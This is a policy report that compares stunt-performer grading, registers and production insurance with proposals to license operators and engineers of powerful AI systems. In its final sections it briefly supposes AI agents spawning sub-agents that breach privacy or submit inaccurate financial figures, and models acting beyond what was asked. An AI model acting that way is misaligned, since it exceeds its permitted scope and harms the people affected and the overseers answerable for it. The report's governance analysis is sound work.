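# Stunt Performer Certification and Insurance as a Model for Licensing Operators of Powerful AI

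## How stunt performers are certified

Stunt performers carry out the dangerous physical action in films and television programmes. A stunt coordinator plans the action, hires the performers and supervises them on set. In several countries a union or professional register grades or lists performers and coordinators, and productions must tell their insurers about stunts to have them covered. Whether a similar arrangement could work for people who operate powerful AI systems depends first on what the stunt schemes require, which is less than the word "certified" suggests.

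Certification is an organisation's statement that a person, company or system has met its standard. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A roster or register is a published list of people who have met an organisation's entry conditions, though people who are not on it may still be free to work. A licence is legal permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden. A stunt driver might have a driving licence, a certificate from an advanced driving course and an entry in a stunt register. Of these, only the licence is legally required to drive on a public road. Insurance gating means that a production cannot in practice go ahead with a stunt until it meets an insurer's conditions for cover.

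A high-capability AI system is a model or agent that could cause serious harm if someone misused it or supervised it badly, for example in cybersecurity or biology. The operator is the person who gives the system its task and permissions and supervises it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and usually employs the operator. The developer is the company that trains the model and offers access to it. On a film set, the operator is most like the stunt coordinator, and the deployer is most like the production company. The developer is only loosely like the manufacturer of an air ram, the device that throws a performer into the air, because an AI system, unlike an air ram, works out for itself how to carry out an instruction.

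### The United States: a contract clause and a voluntary roster

Stunt coordinators typically budget, design and choreograph the action and then cast performers with the right skills, according to *Qualified Danger*, an article by SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen performers. They answer to the producer for the cost, to the director for the quality and to the performers for their safety. Those duties can conflict. Repeating a stunt adds risk and expense, so coordinators often feel pressure to get it in one take.

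The union's main contract with film and television producers sets the binding rule on who may coordinate stunts. Whenever a producer wants a performer to do a stunt, the producer must engage someone "qualified by training and/or experience" in planning, setting up or performing that type of stunt, and that person must be on the set. SAG-AFTRA's *Stunt Coordinator Eligibility Process* reproduces the clause from the 2017 agreement. Because the qualification depends on the type of stunt, twenty years of car work would not obviously qualify someone to supervise a body burn. The clause does not specify an examination, a list or a number of days, and "and/or" means that experience alone can be enough. At least in the 2014 contract, which SAG-AFTRA's *Stunt & Safety Digest* (2016) summarises, the rule does not apply to a stunt performer who plans and performs a stunt that involves no other performers.

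Union members approved a new contract on June 4, 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*. The stunt changes in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) deal with coordinators' pay for work across several episodes of a series, not with qualifications.

The Industry Wide Labor-Management Safety Committee's *Safety Bulletin #4* (2025) recommends somewhat more than the contract requires. It calls for a person qualified by knowledge, experience and training, while the contract accepts either training or experience. It puts the coordinator in charge of the whole stunt, including script review, site selection, testing, rehearsal, and recommending performers and equipment. Before filming, everyone nearby should know the escape routes and who has authority to abort the stunt. Every page of the bulletin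 carries a notice that these are recommended guidelines only.

The roster is separate and newer. SAG-AFTRA's national board approved it in October 2018, after what the union describes as decades of demand from the stunt community, and planned to release the first list to employers in March 2020. To qualify, a person needs 500 working days as a stunt performer or coordinator on productions under the union's contracts, which SAG-AFTRA estimates takes about five years. A stunt day counts only if a recognised coordinator, under contract to the production, was on set and coordinated the stunt.

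After 250 of the required 500 days, a performer may join a mentoring programme, in which experienced coordinators volunteer their time. Mentored days are unpaid, and no more than 25 count towards the 500. After 350 days the performer may work as an apprentice coordinator, but only on a show that needs several coordinators and has a full coordinator as head of department, who is also named on the insurance certificate. Apprentice days can be paid, and all of them count. The union does not exempt veterans from documenting their 500 days.

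The checks rely on paperwork. Applicants first ask payroll companies for letters confirming their employment. For any day the letters don't cover, they must upload a contract, a pay stub, a call sheet and the time sheet known as Exhibit G. No examiner watches the applicant plan or perform a stunt. Applicants also don't need to have coordinated stunts before, since the mentoring and apprenticeship are optional and they can reach 500 days purely as performers.

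SAG-AFTRA says the standard is "not intended to state or verify the level of competency" of the person who meets it, or of any speciality that person claims, such as high falls or body burns. Five hundred days of work earn the same entry whether they were spent on fight scenes or car crashes. The union also calls the process "not mandatory" in its guide for applicants, the *Stunt Coordinator Eligibility Tracker*.

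The roster most plausibly limits who may claim to have completed the process, although the union's wording is unclear. It says that performers who reach 500 days "can present themselves as a stunt coordinator", which sounds like a restriction on the job title. A producer can still hire someone who is not on the roster if that person meets the looser test in the contract.

The contract does require some training. In 2017 negotiations, SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, agreed on a set of safety courses for stunt coordinators. In its notice *New Mandatory Safety Training for Stunt Coordinators Working on AMPTP Productions*, the union warned coordinators that their employment "could be affected" if they did not comply. It added that the notice was unrelated to the coordinator qualification process.

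The required courses are basic and online. Contract Services' *SAG-AFTRA Training List* gives coordinators three courses, covering general production safety, hazard communication and harassment prevention for supervisors. Stunt performers take the general safety course and a harassment course of one or two hours. Only the harassment training must be renewed, every two years, and a searchable list records who has completed which courses. SAG-AFTRA compares the modules to the general safety awareness that workplace regulators expect of any employee, so they do not teach skills such as rigging a fall. US coordinators must take these courses, but the part of certification that takes five years is optional.

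### Britain: a register, "or a person of similar experience"

The British register dates from 1973. The encyclopaedia article *British Stunt Register* says that the performers' union Equity ran the grading for many years with a Joint Industry Stunt Committee and a Joint Industry Grading Scheme, whose members came from producers' associations and large employers such as the BBC and ITV. The joint committee dissolved in 2017. Some of its former members formed a working party to replace it, and the British Stunt Register opened its first dedicated office, at Pinewood Studios, that November. The register's entry in the production directory The Knowledge describes it as an association of stunt professionals that administers the grading scheme and verifies its members' credentials. A professional association now runs the grading, in which employers once had a formal part.

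Applicants to the register must show high-level proficiency in six disciplines, from a list that includes martial arts, horse riding, precision driving and gymnastics, according to The Knowledge's *Your Expert Guide to Britain's Stunt Industry*, which Nikita Mitchell compiled on the register's behalf. Members then move up through grades towards coordinator, and coordinators must also keep their health and safety certificates up to date. The guide is the register's own publicity, which is a reason for caution about its promise to "guarantee" that members meet strict competency requirements. Still, the register makes claims about its members' skill, which SAG-AFTRA declines to do for its roster.

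*Health & Safety and Mental Health*, from London's screen agency, Film London, advises that a recognised coordinator from the register "or a person of similar experience" should directly supervise all stunts. The production company decides whose experience is similar enough, and can do so in two ways.

The shorter route is for people who were graded, paid-up full members of the old joint committee when it dissolved. They also need regular work supervising stunts and health and safety training no more than five years old. Anyone else must have that same work and training, and must also:

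- know the UK's health and safety regulations;
- hold a grade or recognition from a body whose methods someone can verify;
- have performed and coordinated comparable stunts, or bring in an expert if nobody has done the stunt before;
- have shown thorough risk assessment on other productions;
- understand the different levels of skill that the stunt team will need.

This test is more thorough than a count of days, particularly because it requires experience of comparable stunts. But the company that wants the stunt filmed also judges whether its own coordinator is good enough. Film London gives the coordinator some protection. No cast or crew member may insist on a performer whose competence the coordinator doubts, and a coordinator who is pressured to go ahead anyway should report it to the local film contact.

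### Australia and New Zealand: grades for each kind of work

In Australia, a union, the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), grades stunt performers. Its stunt committee runs the National Stunt Grading System. According to MEAA's *Stunt Performers*, the system is meant to verify that a person has adequate experience and knowledge and is qualified for stunt work, which is nearly the opposite of SAG-AFTRA's disclaimer.

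Stunt Book Australia's *Qualification Info* summarises the system's five grades, each of which limits the work a person may accept. A provisional stunt actor may do background action and group stunts, and stays at that grade for at least a year. A full stunt actor, with at least 50 days on camera across five productions, may do "mainline" stunts, meaning featured action such as high falls and fire burns. The next two grades are safety supervisor and assistant stunt coordinator, and neither may accept work as a coordinator "under any circumstances". Coordinators need at least ten years in the industry and 300 days of mainline stunt work. They also need 150 days as an assistant coordinator, or 100 days in that role and 100 as a safety supervisor, spread over at least ten productions.

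Applicants must show skills as well as days worked. The six skill categories are body control, heights, vehicles, animals, water and fire. A provisional stunt actor needs competence in four of the first five, including body control, and a full stunt actor needs advanced skills in five of the six. A companion page to Stunt Book Australia's *Qualification Info* lists the evidence required, which varies by skill. For gymnastics or boxing, a year of active involvement with competition results or a coach's reference is enough. Scuba diving requires a certificate and ten logged dives in the past twelve months. For falls, the applicant must drop at least six metres into a fall-arrest device while a stunt coordinator watches. For fire, the applicant must have assisted on at least five burns and performed one that covered both arms, both legs and the back.

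New Zealand's scheme is similar, but a professional guild runs it. The Stunt Guild of New Zealand's *Grading Procedure Manual* (2021) sets out five levels, from probation stunt performer to stunt coordinator. A panel of three people, at least two of them graded coordinators, decides each application. A majority is enough for the first four levels, but a new coordinator needs a unanimous vote.

Candidates for that top level must have spent at least three years and 200 days as an assistant coordinator, a grade that requires ten years in the industry. They submit a logbook, three breakdowns of stunts with risk assessments, at least three recommendations from graded coordinators, and first aid and workplace safety qualifications. They must also submit their safety record, including any accident that involved injury, death or serious damage to property, which the US and Toronto lists do not require.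 A grandfather clause covers assistants with 25 years' experience, more than 200 stunts and more than 50 productions, at the grading committee's discretion.

The guild allows nobody to work above their grade without a dispensation. As a private society, it has no obvious power over non-members, so it applies its rules to them through its members. A coordinator who wants to bring in an overseas specialist must first obtain a letter of dispensation, with certificates or references as proof of competence. Overseas coordinators must normally work alongside a graded local coordinator. Members who break the rules can lose their membership.

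Both countries require people to assist a coordinator for a long period before taking charge, which the US roster leaves optional. This requirement may matter more than the total number of days to anyone thinking of copying these schemes, because performing a stunt and supervising one are different jobs, and a count of performing days mostly measures experience in the first.

### Canada: a registry for those who want to be on it

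ACTRA Toronto's *Stunt Coordinator Registry* is the simplest of the schemes. The Toronto branch of the Canadian performers' union lists coordinators who have belonged to it or a comparable union for at least ten years, have worked at least 425 days as stunt performers and are at least 28. The union calls the registry voluntary, and coordinators who qualify ask by email to be included. People who fall short can apply under special circumstances. A veteran coordinator advises on those cases, and an unsuccessful applicant can appeal twice.

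In British Columbia, the union's contract is less strict about performers than the US contract is about coordinators. UBCP/ACTRA's *Frequently Referenced Stunt Language & Summaries* says producers must engage qualified stunt performers for risky work "whenever possible". When it is not possible, other performers may negotiate an extra fee or refuse the work and still receive full pay. The requirements for coordinators also loosen as the budget shrinks. On the lowest-budget productions, a producer who does not use a coordinator from the national registry may hire an apprentice with only 100 days as a stunt performer, provided the apprentice has also taken general safety and supervisor training, according to UBCP/ACTRA's *Ultra-Low Budget Production and Stunts*. The 100-day rule presumably exists because small productions cannot afford veteran coordinators, although a smaller budget does not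 make a stunt less dangerous.

The table sets the schemes side by side, using the requirements for coordinators.

| Scheme | Who decides | Experience required | Evidence of skill | Compulsory? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US roster | SAG-AFTRA | 500 days | None beyond employment records | No | Nobody; employers can consult the list |
| US safety courses | Union and studios, by contract | None | Three online courses | Yes, under the union contract | The parties to the contract |
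| British Stunt Register | The register | Rises with each grade | Six disciplines at entry; safety certificates | No; Film London accepts similar experience | The production company judges equivalents |
| Australian grading | MEAA's stunt committee | 10 years, 300 days of mainline stunts, plus time as an assistant | Certificates, references, witnessed falls | By the union's rules | The union, by granting or refusing grades |
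| New Zealand grading | Stunt Guild of New Zealand panel | 3 years and 200 days as an assistant, after 10 years in the industry | Logbook, risk assessments, references, safety record | By the guild's rules | The guild, which can revoke membership |
| Toronto registry | ACTRA Toronto | 10 years' union membership, 425 days | None | No | Nobody; producers can request the list |

### Where the law comes in

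Most of these schemes are professional or contractual, and none of the bodies that run them presents its grade or listing as a state licence. The American rule about a qualified person is a term of a union contract, so it binds only the producers who have signed that contract. Films made outside the contract are still subject to ordinary workplace law.

Workplace law applies to stunts mainly through general duties on businesses, which extend well beyond stunt work. The Stunt Guild of New Zealand points applicants to the Health and Safety at Work Act. Its *Apply* page summarises section 36 as requiring a business to provide the information, training, instruction and supervision necessary to protect people, so far as is reasonably practicable. A guild grade is one way for a production to show that it chose a competent coordinator. British Columbia's law similarly places responsibilities on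 supervisors, which is why the union there requires supervisor training for apprentice coordinators.

In Britain, the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, deals with the production company. *Health and safety for production companies*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the regulator has prosecuted such companies. It also describes two cases that concerned how the production had handled risk, not anyone's grade. After contestants on *Squid Game: The Challenge* complained of hypothermia and nerve damage, the regulator reminded the producers to plan properly for risk and took no further action. After a cameraman died in Ghana in 2017 during the filming of *Black Earth Rising*, an inquest found that the risk to life had not been "effectively recognised" shortly before the stunt.

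Whether the law requires certification is least clear in Australia. In Stage 32's *Stunt Performing*, a stunt performer writes that accreditation by the union is "compulsory for anyone wanting to work in film and on TV" there. This is good evidence that accreditation feels compulsory to someone looking for work, and the flat prohibitions in the grade descriptions support that reading. But it is weak evidence of a legal requirement, because neither MEAA nor Stunt Book Australia cites a statute when describing the grades. If the rule rests on the union and hiring custom rather than a statute, a producer who hires an ungraded performer risks a union dispute and trouble finding a crew, but the hiring is not an offence in itself.

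## What insurers ask before covering a stunt

A production usually buys several insurance policies, and one bad fall can lead to claims on most of them. The policies differ mainly in who receives the money.

| Policy | Who receives the money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General liability (public liability in Britain) | People outside the production whom it injures or whose property it damages | A stunt car hits a bystander |
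| Cast cover | The production company | The lead actor is hurt and filming stops |
| Workers' compensation (US) | The injured employee, whoever was at fault | A stunt performer breaks a leg |
| Employers' liability (Britain) | The injured employee, if the employer is legally to blame | A harness that the employer failed to check gives way |
| Accident cover | The injured person or their family, usually in fixed sums | A performer can't work for two months |

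Liability cover is the usual minimum. The *Production Portfolio Application* (2011), a form from the US broker ProductionInsurance.com for productions costing up to $15 million, makes general liability the only policy that every applicant must buy. Sky's *Insurance* (2024), the British broadcaster's rules for companies that make its programmes, requires both public liability and employers' liability.

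Cast cover protects the budget, because the crew and equipment still cost money while production waits for an actor to recover. Daniel Craig tore a meniscus during a stunt for the James Bond film *Spectre* and needed surgery, which caused a long delay. Furtschegger (2019), in *Lights! Camera! Insurance!*, puts the cost of shooting a blockbuster at up to half a million dollars a day. Fireman's Fund, then a leading film insurer, paid out more on cast cover than on any other type of cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Glamour & Risk* (2000). Insurers therefore have a strong reason to keep stars away from stunts. The highest level of cast cover on the *Production Portfolio Application* requires the actor to have a full medical and sign a statement that they will not take part in hazardous activities.

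Workers' compensation pays injured employees without requiring them to prove fault, and in return they usually lose the right to sue their employer. The advertising and payroll company XR explains to its clients that private accident cover doesn't give employers this protection from lawsuits. On US films, the legal employer is often a payroll company. Its workers' compensation policy covers the cast and crew, so it also has a reason to ask about stunts.

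### One fall, from script to certificate

Suppose a script has a character fall 20 feet from a balcony. The paperwork below comes from the United States, Britain and Canada, so no single production would complete all of it.

The producer first has to disclose the stunt. British policyholders must tell the insurer every material fact that they know or ought to know. Performance Film & Media Insurance's *Filmmakers factsheet* (2020) lists dangerous films, previous claims and convictions as examples. Sky wants its broker to have details of anything resembling a stunt, including handbrake turns and work at height.

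American producers have a more immediate reason to disclose. ProductionInsurance.com's standard policies exclude stunts, but its page *Eligible Stunts* offers a "buyback", in which the production declares a stunt and pays to lift the exclusion. A fall from a balcony is uninsured if the producer never declares it. Under the broker's *Animals, Stunt, Precision Driving & Pyrotechnics Declaration Form*, a producer who deliberately misleads the insurer, or fails to pass on new information that makes the application misleading, risks losing the whole policy.

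Next comes the questionnaire. Early in the *Production Portfolio Application*, the producer must say whether there will be any unprotected heights above 15 feet, so the balcony would probably attract attention before anyone reached the stunt pages. Those pages call for:

- a detailed description of the scene and its dates;
- the names of the stunt coordinators or other professionals, "if any";
- whether those people are licensed;
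- any permits required, and whether the production has them;
- the safety precautions;
- any cast members in or near the stunt;
- the number and top speed of any vehicles, and any collisions or explosions.

The producer must also attach a synopsis of the stunt and the coordinator's résumé. Other forms require less. The online *Stunt Questionnaire* requires a yes or no answer on whether the production is using a coordinator, but the coordinator's contact details and a link to their IMDb credits are optional. USI's *Take1 Motion Picture and Television Companies Application* has a line for the coordinator's name and telephone number.

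Under the Government of Ontario's *Guideline No. 5*, the production company should also send the insurer the full stunt plan, which the stunt coordinator writes for each sequence. Each union involved gets a copy too. The plan for the balcony would cover the balcony's condition ("rusty iron balcony" is one of the guideline's own examples), the hazards to each character, and the safety and medical staff on hand. It would also set out how to abort the stunt, respond to a communication failure and evacuate anyone injured. The coordinator draws a diagram and signs the plan, and the producer signs to accept it.

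The companion *Guideline No. 4* makes the producer, or someone the producer chooses, responsible for sending the plan. If the stunt changes on the day, the team should review the entire plan again. Neither guideline calls for the production to wait for the insurer's approval, so the insurer has a veto only if the insurance contract gives it one.

The underwriter decides for the insurer whether to accept the risk, on what conditions and at what price. Allianz's *Lights camera insurance* describes how underwriters meet brokers, clients, special effects managers and technical crews well before filming, and how a risk engineer is often on set for blockbusters. Allianz may then require a stunt double or a rewritten scene. For the balcony scene, that could mean filming the actor at the railing and using a stunt performer for the fall.

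Small productions get less attention, but a broker may still suggest changes. In *Glamour & Risk*, the Californian broker Richard Rutkin recalls a music video whose makers wanted to set someone on fire. He suggested adding the flames digitally or rewriting the scene, because the premium was too small for the risk. He would often accept a stunt on a small production if it was not too extreme and the production had "qualified personnel". Joseph Fitzgerald, an underwriter at Fireman's Fund, said that the producer's or director's experience, the location and the weather all affected the price.

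Insurers seem to have rarely refused coverage outright. Kent Hamilton, a Hollywood broker, told Insurance Journal that there were very few productions he could not insure, though he had turned away producers who refused to protect their people properly. Competition may have made insurers more accommodating. Some people in the business thought insurers were collecting barely half the premium they should, and a producer who disliked one insurer's conditions could presumably look for another. These interviews date from 2000, and prices have certainly changed since, but insurers still have an incentive to win business by asking for less.

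If the underwriter accepts the fall, the production may have to pay more. Sky's standard rate for scripted programmes is 0.509% of direct costs, so the premium for a drama with £1 million of direct costs would be £5,090, plus 12% tax. If the standard policy doesn't cover a high-risk activity, the production must discuss it separately with the broker and budget for any extra premium. Sky's scheme does not include personal accident cover, which the production must arrange with Sky if the risk of injury is obvious.

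The underwriter can also cover part of the risk and exclude the rest. ProductionInsurance.com's declaration form allows choreographed falls but excludes workers' compensation for any fall of more than three feet. It also excludes workers' compensation for car chases and choreographed fights, even fights without physical contact. A producer who paid for the buyback could therefore be insured if a falling performer injured a passer-by, while the performer would still have no workers' compensation under that programme.

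A production's payroll company might provide workers' compensation for stunts. Entertainment Partners, which runs payroll for US productions, must approve a stunt before it will cover the people taking part, according to its *Insurance Requirements and Questionnaire* (2021). The company asks for the coordinators' names, the safety precautions, the participants' experience and the distance to the nearest emergency hospital.

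Finally, the production needs a certificate of insurance, a document showing which policies it holds and their limits. Entertainment Partners, a payroll company, will not process payroll until it has received and approved the certificate. It asks for at least $1 million of general liability cover per incident, and $10 million of aircraft liability cover if the production uses aircraft. Payroll companies can therefore enforce insurance gating too, and a producer whose insurer asked few questions about the balcony could still be unable to pay the crew.

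### Résumés for stunts, licences for explosives

The *Production Portfolio Application* comes closest to requiring the certificate that insurers are commonly believed to demand, because it includes a question about whether the stunt professionals are "Licensed". It does not specify the licence or the issuer, or indicate that the answer must be yes. The question may be there because the same page covers pyrotechnics, helicopters and boats, for which licences exist. For the fall, the coordinator's résumé is a firmer requirement than a licence.

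Pyrotechnics are different. The *Declaration Form* divides fireworks and most other pyrotechnic effects into four levels of risk:

| Level | Minimum distance from the public | Fire department | Licensed pyrotechnician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 500 feet | No permit needed | Not required |
| Moderate | 250 feet | No permit needed | Not required |
| Medium | 100 feet | Permit, and firefighters present | Must be present |
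| High | Close to the public | Permit, and firefighters present | Must be present |

The *Stunt Questionnaire* uses the same levels for fireworks. Neither form has a similar rule for falls or fights, however high or violent. If the pyrotechnician supplies a certificate of insurance that also covers the production company, the declaration form offers only one category, minimal risk, and sets no conditions about distance or licences. The broker seems to care less about the credential when another insurer will pay first.

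The most likely reason for the difference is that governments license people to handle explosives, whereas unions, guilds and registers produce the stunt grades and rosters. An insurer can ask for a pyrotechnician's licence and know that a public authority issued it. The United States has no equivalent document for high falls, and SAG-AFTRA does not vouch for the competence of the people on its roster. Under Ontario's stunt plan, the coordinator should likewise verify that performers hold any licence or card the stunt requires, such as a motorcycle licence or scuba certification, but the guideline does not mention a guild grade.

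### How far "no certificate, no cover" holds

None of these brokers, insurers and payroll companies makes a guild certificate a condition of cover on its forms, so the belief is literally wrong about stunts. A weaker version is true, because insurers want to know who is in charge and what that person has done before, and an underwriter who is unhappy with the answer can charge more or decline. A place on a roster or a high grade would strengthen a coordinator's résumé. An individual underwriter might also insist on one after reading the application, and a standard form would not show that.

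At least one policy makes an industry grade a condition of cover, though for special effects rather than stunts. Hiscox's *Policy Schedule* for 2025 sets out the group insurance for members of Bectu, a British union for film, television and theatre workers. Each member has up to £10 million of public liability cover, and accident cover that pays a £20,000 lump sum or £100 a week. Hiscox will not pay claims arising from physical or pyrotechnic effects on film, television and advertising sets unless the member followed Bectu's code of practice and worked within their grade under the Joint Industry Grading Scheme. For off-the-shelf stage pyrotechnics, the member need only have taken a basic safety course and followed the manufacturer's instructions.

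The same policy excludes "any stunt performing or co-ordinating" from both the liability and the accident cover. It insures graded effects technicians for work within their grade, but does not cover stunt work even by a coordinator at the top of the British register. The scheme was still on offer in November 2026, according to Bectu's *Insurance for freelancers* (2026), although the terms may have changed at renewal. The policy is for individual workers, and a production's own policy might well cover the same stunt.

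Guild membership can affect how much cover someone gets. The *Production Portfolio Application* lists travel accident cover of $1 million for guild members and options from $50,000 to $500,000 for everyone else. The higher sum probably reflects what union contracts require, and getting it doesn't depend on a test of skill.

The belief may have grown out of other organisations' demands. Film London wants a coordinator from the British Stunt Register or someone with similar experience. DePaul University, in Chicago, tells film students to hire a "certified" coordinator for some stunts, and requires stunt performers to carry their own insurance. A producer who comes across these rules while arranging insurance could easily attribute them to the insurer. The word "certificate" adds to the confusion, since the certificate a production must have is usually the certificate of insurance. In Canada,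 the union requires insurance. York University's *Student Film Production Insurance* says that any film using ACTRA members must have accident cover, or an equivalent to workers' compensation, throughout filming.

### India: stunts without insurance

In India, stunt performers worked for years without the insurance that is supposed to limit dangerous work. Ejaz Gulab, general secretary of the Movie Stunt Artist Association, said in 2017 that the association had approached producers and insurance companies over the years, but they "didn't agree to provide insurance to us". This is the association's account, and the insurers' reasons are unknown. The actor Akshay Kumar, a former stuntman, then set up a group scheme with the heart surgeon Ramakanta Panda.

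The scheme covered 380 performers aged 18 to 55, according to Silverscreen India's *Akshay Kumar To Launch Insurance Scheme For Stunt Performers*. Each could receive up to 600,000 rupees of hospital treatment for a stunt injury, at about 4,000 hospitals that would bill the insurer directly. If a performer died, a person of their choice would receive 1 million rupees. Insurance Business put those sums at about $9,300 and $15,500 at the time.

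Deccan Chronicle's *Akshay insures over 650 stunt professionals* reported that by 2025 the scheme covered more than 650 people for 500,000 to 550,000 rupees each. It drew new attention after the stunt performer S. M. Raju died on the set of the Tamil film *Vettuvam*. Most Indian stunt performers were still freelancers with no formal contract or medical benefits from their employers.

The refusals had not stopped the stunts. Producers could film without covering the performers, so the performers bore the risk. Insurance can prevent a stunt only if someone else refuses to proceed without it, as Entertainment Partners does when it withholds payroll. Kumar's scheme gave performers valuable protection, but it did not create such a requirement. It covers performers on and off the set, so the insurer has little reason to examine any particular stunt before filming.

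## The case for licensing people who operate powerful AI

A licence for AI operators would be stricter than most arrangements on film sets. Its nearest equivalent there is the pyrotechnician's licence, not the stunt coordinator's grade. Advocates of licensing therefore have to show that the operator matters enough to justify a legal barrier.

Suppose two companies use the same AI agent to speed up their websites. At the first, the operator gives the agent a copy of the code and approves each change before it goes live. At the second, the operator gives it the administrator password for the live site, tells it to fix whatever is slow, and leaves it unsupervised. The second company is far more likely to lose its customers' data, even though the model and its safety testing are identical. The operator chose the task, the permissions and the amount of supervision, and inspecting the model beforehand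 could not have revealed those choices. Deliberate misuse also starts with the operator's choice of task, such as telling the agent to break into a website.

A licence could make both problems less common. Operators would have to learn the basic ways agents go wrong before using one on a live system. The licensing body would also keep a record of each operator across jobs. At present, a company can dismiss an operator for leaving an agent unsupervised, and the next employer may never hear about it. An operator who could lose a licence would also have a reason to refuse reckless instructions that a manager would find hard to reject.

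The main licensing proposals use drivers, doctors, civil engineers and people who buy cryptocurrency as their models. They do not mention stunt work, so this report has to assemble the comparison from separate sources.

### The AI Driver's Licence

The simplest proposal is the AI Driver's Licence, which dates from when GPT-4o was among the leading models. Users of advanced AI systems would need a licence, and suppliers would have to check that their customers had one. Both would face penalties for breaking the rules. The proposal calls the supplier the "deployer", but the duty to check licences would often fall on the developer, which sells access directly.

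An international body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, would set the requirements so that each country would not have to write its own. Independent organisations would issue the licences. Governments would audit the issuers and investigate whether suppliers were checking licences.

The course would cover ethics and safety and take roughly five to twelve hours, including the exam. Candidates could study and prove their identity online, then receive the licence as soon as they passed. The price would be low, and governments might pay it at first so that fewer people were tempted to avoid the scheme. The scheme is partly modelled on an online research ethics course that PhysioNet, a medical database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, requires before it shares patient data.

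The proposal would create a single class of licence. Drivers need a separate licence for lorries, but types of AI model change so quickly that a similar division might soon be out of date. The licence would be permanent although, according to the proposal, an expiry date might be wise for the same reason. The proposal cites evidence linking background checks on American gun buyers to a 15% fall in homicides, but rejects checks on AI users on the grounds that they would cost too much, take too long and meet too much resistance.

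The choice of systems is the weakest part of the design. The licence would cover systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, largely based on their area of use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A college administrator who used software to sort applications could need a licence, while someone who used a general-purpose agent to hunt for security flaws might not. To cover high-capability systems, a licence would have to depend on what the system can do. The proposal discusses such definitions but uses the Act's category because policymakers would find it more concrete.

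The licence is mainly meant to reduce malicious use and carelessness within organisations. Without background checks, a fraudster could pass the ethics course. The identity check is more likely to deter the fraudster, because it would leave a real name on file.

Competition between the independent issuers could also weaken the exams. The proposal predicts that the cheapest and most convenient licences will be the most successful, and counts this as an advantage because people would adopt the scheme quickly. But an issuer that failed many candidates would lose business to one that failed few. Stunt performers in Australia or New Zealand can't choose an easier issuer, because one body grades them. Government audits would have to keep the exams rigorous, and the proposal does not explain how.

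The proposal acknowledges that a licence does not make the model itself behave safely, even if the user does everything right, and it doesn't claim to deal with existential risks from AI.

### The Autonomous License Compact

RealistSec's *The Autonomous License Compact* is more ambitious and gives much more attention to money. It concerns agents that can spend funds, run code and create further agents. In its main example, a user gives an agent a business process to manage. That agent creates a second one for a specialist task, and the second creates a third, which breaches someone's privacy or submits inaccurate financial figures. The user may not know that the third agent exists. RealistSec thinks liability would probably fall on the user, the deployer or the developer, but nobody can be sure which. A registry would therefore record which agent created which, and under whose licence.

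The test follows the British rules for buying complex crypto assets, which require platforms to check customers' identity and quiz them about the risks. Candidates would answer questions about legal liability, how agents create other agents, the kinds of harm agents can cause, and how to set their permissions and shut them down. Anyone who failed twice would have to wait 24 hours, and after six attempts they would have to seek training or advice. Candidates would not need a degree, and RealistSec's example of a successful one is a 17-year-old developer working in a garage.

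Not everyone who worked with agents would need a licence. The "Fleet & Driver" model divides the duties between companies and individuals:

| Who | What they could do | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Junior developer | Write agents and test them in isolation | No licence, but supervision by a licensed operator |
| Licensed operator | Release agents onto live systems | The test and an identity check |
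| Individual or start-up | Run low-risk agents | One operator's licence |
| Company automating its business | Run agents that deal with customers | A permit, enough licensed operators, incident reporting and liability insurance |
| Bank or infrastructure company | Run many agents together on critical work | A full permit, insurance, audit trails and a named operator for each system |

The licensed operator would review an agent and digitally sign off on it before release. The operator would answer for negligence, and the company would pay for the damage. This is the part of the Compact most like an Ontario film set, where the coordinator signs the stunt plan and the production company buys the insurance. The junior developer would learn by working under someone allowed to take charge, as an assistant coordinator does in Australia.

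RealistSec presents the licence as a bargain. Operators would get more capable models that refuse fewer requests. Deployers would find it easier to buy insurance, because an underwriter could see who was in charge and what that person had shown they knew. Developers who checked a user's licence would get a safe harbour from liability for what that user's agents did.

Unlike any stunt register, the licensing body could also cut off an agent's access to the model soon after revoking the operator's licence, because the agent would need to renew its permission every 15 minutes. Any simple program the agent had already started might keep running, but the agent could no longer correct or redirect it.

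The insurance argument is plausible, though RealistSec overstates it by claiming that no underwriter will cover commercial agents. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers are already exposed to losses from agents through policies that were not priced for them, and that exclusions are growing. Some companies are therefore covered almost by accident, and may soon lose that cover. A licence would help them only if licensed operators cause fewer losses, and insurers would need years of claims to find out. Film insurers manage without a licence for stunt coordinators, but underwriters would probably use an AI licence if a government backed it, as with pyrotechnics licences.

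The safe harbour is harder to defend, because a model could do something nobody had asked for even if its operator followed every rule. The developer is best placed to fix that fault, but under the Compact it would owe the victim nothing. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, recommends nearly the opposite for the near term, a strict liability rule under which victims need not prove that anyone was careless. Professional standards of care would come later, for work that requires discretionary judgement.

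Fewer safeguards for licence holders is also an odd reward, since a production keeps the airbag even when the stunt coordinator has a high grade. Some users do have good reasons to want fewer refusals, including security researchers who must study attacks to stop them, but passing a quiz that allows six attempts is weak evidence that someone has such a reason.

RealistSec admits that licensed operators could still cause harm, that some damage would occur before anyone revoked a licence, and that other countries might not join. It also admits that people who run models on their own computers would escape the checks altogether.

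### Licensing the engineers instead

Lawyers have written more about licensing the people who build AI than those who operate it. In the Law Gazette in late 2023, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman pointed out that surgeons need a licence, while the designers of software that diagnoses cancer do not. They proposed regulating anyone who develops AI systems for pay, based on what they do rather than their job title, much as British financial regulation does. A licence for operators would also need to be defined by activity, because operators come from almost every occupation.

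Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest proposal, which an article in Lawfare describes as "self-governance with the force of law". Engineers would need a federal licence to build commercial AI products, but not for academic research or open-source work. A board that included members of the public would decide who counts as an AI engineer, set technical and ethical standards, and investigate complaints. It could fine engineers, require training, restrict their work or revoke their licences.

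Sharma hopes licensing would give engineers some independence from their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if the result would be malpractice, and a licensed engineer could likewise refuse an unsafe deadline. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, so they would have a financial reason not to give such orders. The insurance would also compensate victims when the engineer couldn't afford to.

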